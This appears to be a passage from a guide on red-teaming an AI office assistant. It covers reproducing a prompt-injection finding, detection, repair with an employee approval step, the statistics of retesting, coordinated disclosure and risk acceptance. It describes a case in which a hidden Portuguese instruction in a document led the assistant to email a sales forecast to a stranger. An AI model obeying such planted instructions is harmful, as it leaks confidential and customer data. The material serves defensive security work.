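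Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from answering customers, which may be one of the main reasons the company bought it. Requiring an employee's approval is a reasonable compromise. The assistant sends mail outside the company in 40,000 sessions a month, or about one per employee per working day, so asking for approval each time would be tolerable. An employee who had asked only for a summary would have good reason to refuse to let the assistant send the forecast to a stranger. The approval request should appear outside the assistant's reply, because a misled model could describe the message falsely.

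Making attacks harder is still worthwhile because fewer bad requests reach busy employees, and attackers who have to refine their wording leave failed tool calls that the blue team can detect.

### Passing the finding on

Before anyone changes the assistant, a second member of the red team tries to reproduce the failure from the written finding alone. If the failure occurs in 2% of attempts, ten attempts would miss it about 82% of the time, and the tester would need about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

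The blue team then uses the logs to build a detector. It should do this before the owner finishes the repair, because the live assistant has the same weakness until then. If an unannounced exercise is still running, the control group has to decide whether to tell the blue team early. A serious weakness in the live system justifies telling them, even though it spoils the test.

Threat hunters search old records for the same behaviour. In the example, they found that a hidden instruction in Portuguese had already caused the AI system to send the sales forecast to a stranger. That makes the repair more urgent, and the company may have to notify people whose information was in the document. It also gives the red team a real attack to include in the retest.

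The system owner repairs the copy first and tells the blue team what changed, since a repair can disable a detector. For example, if the repaired assistant submits messages to employees for approval instead of sending them, a detector that watches only sent mail will miss the attempts that employees reject.

Finally, the red team gets a description of the repair and tries variants designed to get around it. The owner should not see these variants in advance. Once the results are available, the manager who accepts the remaining risk decides whether to close the finding.

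### Working out the retest

If the red team makes 300 independent attempts on the repaired copy, using new variants, and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p* per attempt, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper limit. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts, here 3/300, gives approximately the same limit.

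If the success rate were 1%, an outsider who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 attempts are too few to show that.

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper limit | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
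| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The clean result shows that the repair probably helped, provided the new variants are as strong as the old attacks. If attacks still succeeded 2% of the time, as in the first test, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be only about 0.2%. The team should check the variants by running them on the unrepaired version too. If that version also resists all 300, the attacks were weak and the retest provides little evidence about the repair.

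An automated attacker could make 3,000 attempts overnight, but the table applies only if the attempts are independent. Sending the same email 3,000 times doesn't meet that condition, because it mostly tests that one email.

A fix tested only on known attacks looks better than it is. Some of the six successful attacks may have worked by chance. If each works 2% of the time, replaying each once would produce no successes about 89% of the time, even without a fix. The engineers have also seen these attacks and may have built a filter that recognises little else. As *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* warns, fixing one example does not prove that the broader kind of failure has gone.

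The 300 attempts matter more after retraining, because the company has little other evidence that the repair worked. If the owner has removed a permission instead, an engineer can also read the rule that enforces the restriction, and the red team can concentrate on other routes, such as shared links. The retest should also include the ordinary tasks from the baseline, to check that the repair has not blocked legitimate work.

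After any later change to the model, filters, documents or tools, the company should rerun the successful attacks and add some new variants.

### Coordinated disclosure when products share a model

The company's approval step protects only its own mail. Other products built on the same model may have the same weakness, so the company should inform the model provider, and any supplier whose software contributed to it, before telling anyone else. The company's own testers may publish only under a written agreement on timing, and outside assessors at AI developers also work under publication limits.

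Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific case as a separate vulnerability. Conventional security publicly catalogues types of weakness in CWE and individual flaws in CVE. In the office assistant's case, the class is obeying instructions in retrieved text, and the leak is one vulnerability. The company can fix its own leak while the wider weakness remains, and it should state clearly in its report which of the two it has fixed.

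The case for publishing is stronger than usual because other companies can protect themselves without a patch. Once they know that attachments can trigger the sending tool, they can restrict that tool the same day. Publicity also puts pressure on a slow provider, and attackers may already know the method. But anyone could copy a working attack and use it against many products at once. With ordinary software, publication can wait until the supplier releases a patch, but a complete patch for prompt injection may never arrive.

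The longer disclosure periods that Sinha and colleagues suggest are hard to justify for open-source models, because developers cannot fix the models after release. A short delay would still give operators time to restrict permissions.

The history of SQL injection suggests that publishing a flaw may not be enough to get it fixed. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but according to David C it peaked only around 2010, and better defaults came after a decade of break-ins and leaks. Keeping the attack secret would probably not have made developers act sooner.

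A sensible compromise is to publish the type of weakness, the conditions under which it occurs and the protective measures early, but withhold the working attack until an agreed date. The provider should have to give a specific reason for any extension. If threat hunters find that someone is already using the attack, the warning should go out at once, because delay would then mainly keep potential victims uninformed.

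### Accepting the remaining risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an organisation's policies define who is legally accountable for its agents and who owns their risks. At the company, the manager who owns these risks can accept the risk that rivals learn the company's plans, but cannot waive customers' privacy rights or the company's legal duties. Documents containing customers' data may therefore need stricter limits, even if the manager would accept the risk of a leak.

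The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that reads confidential documents does not meet that standard. The company could comply by blocking the assistant's access to those documents, but the assistant would then be much less useful for work on contracts and forecasts. If the manager decides against the advice, they should record the reason and what protects the documents instead.

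The record should also include the 1% upper limit, because "no successful attacks" could lead a later reader to think the risk is zero. If the company later removes the approval step because employees find it annoying, the manager has to decide again.
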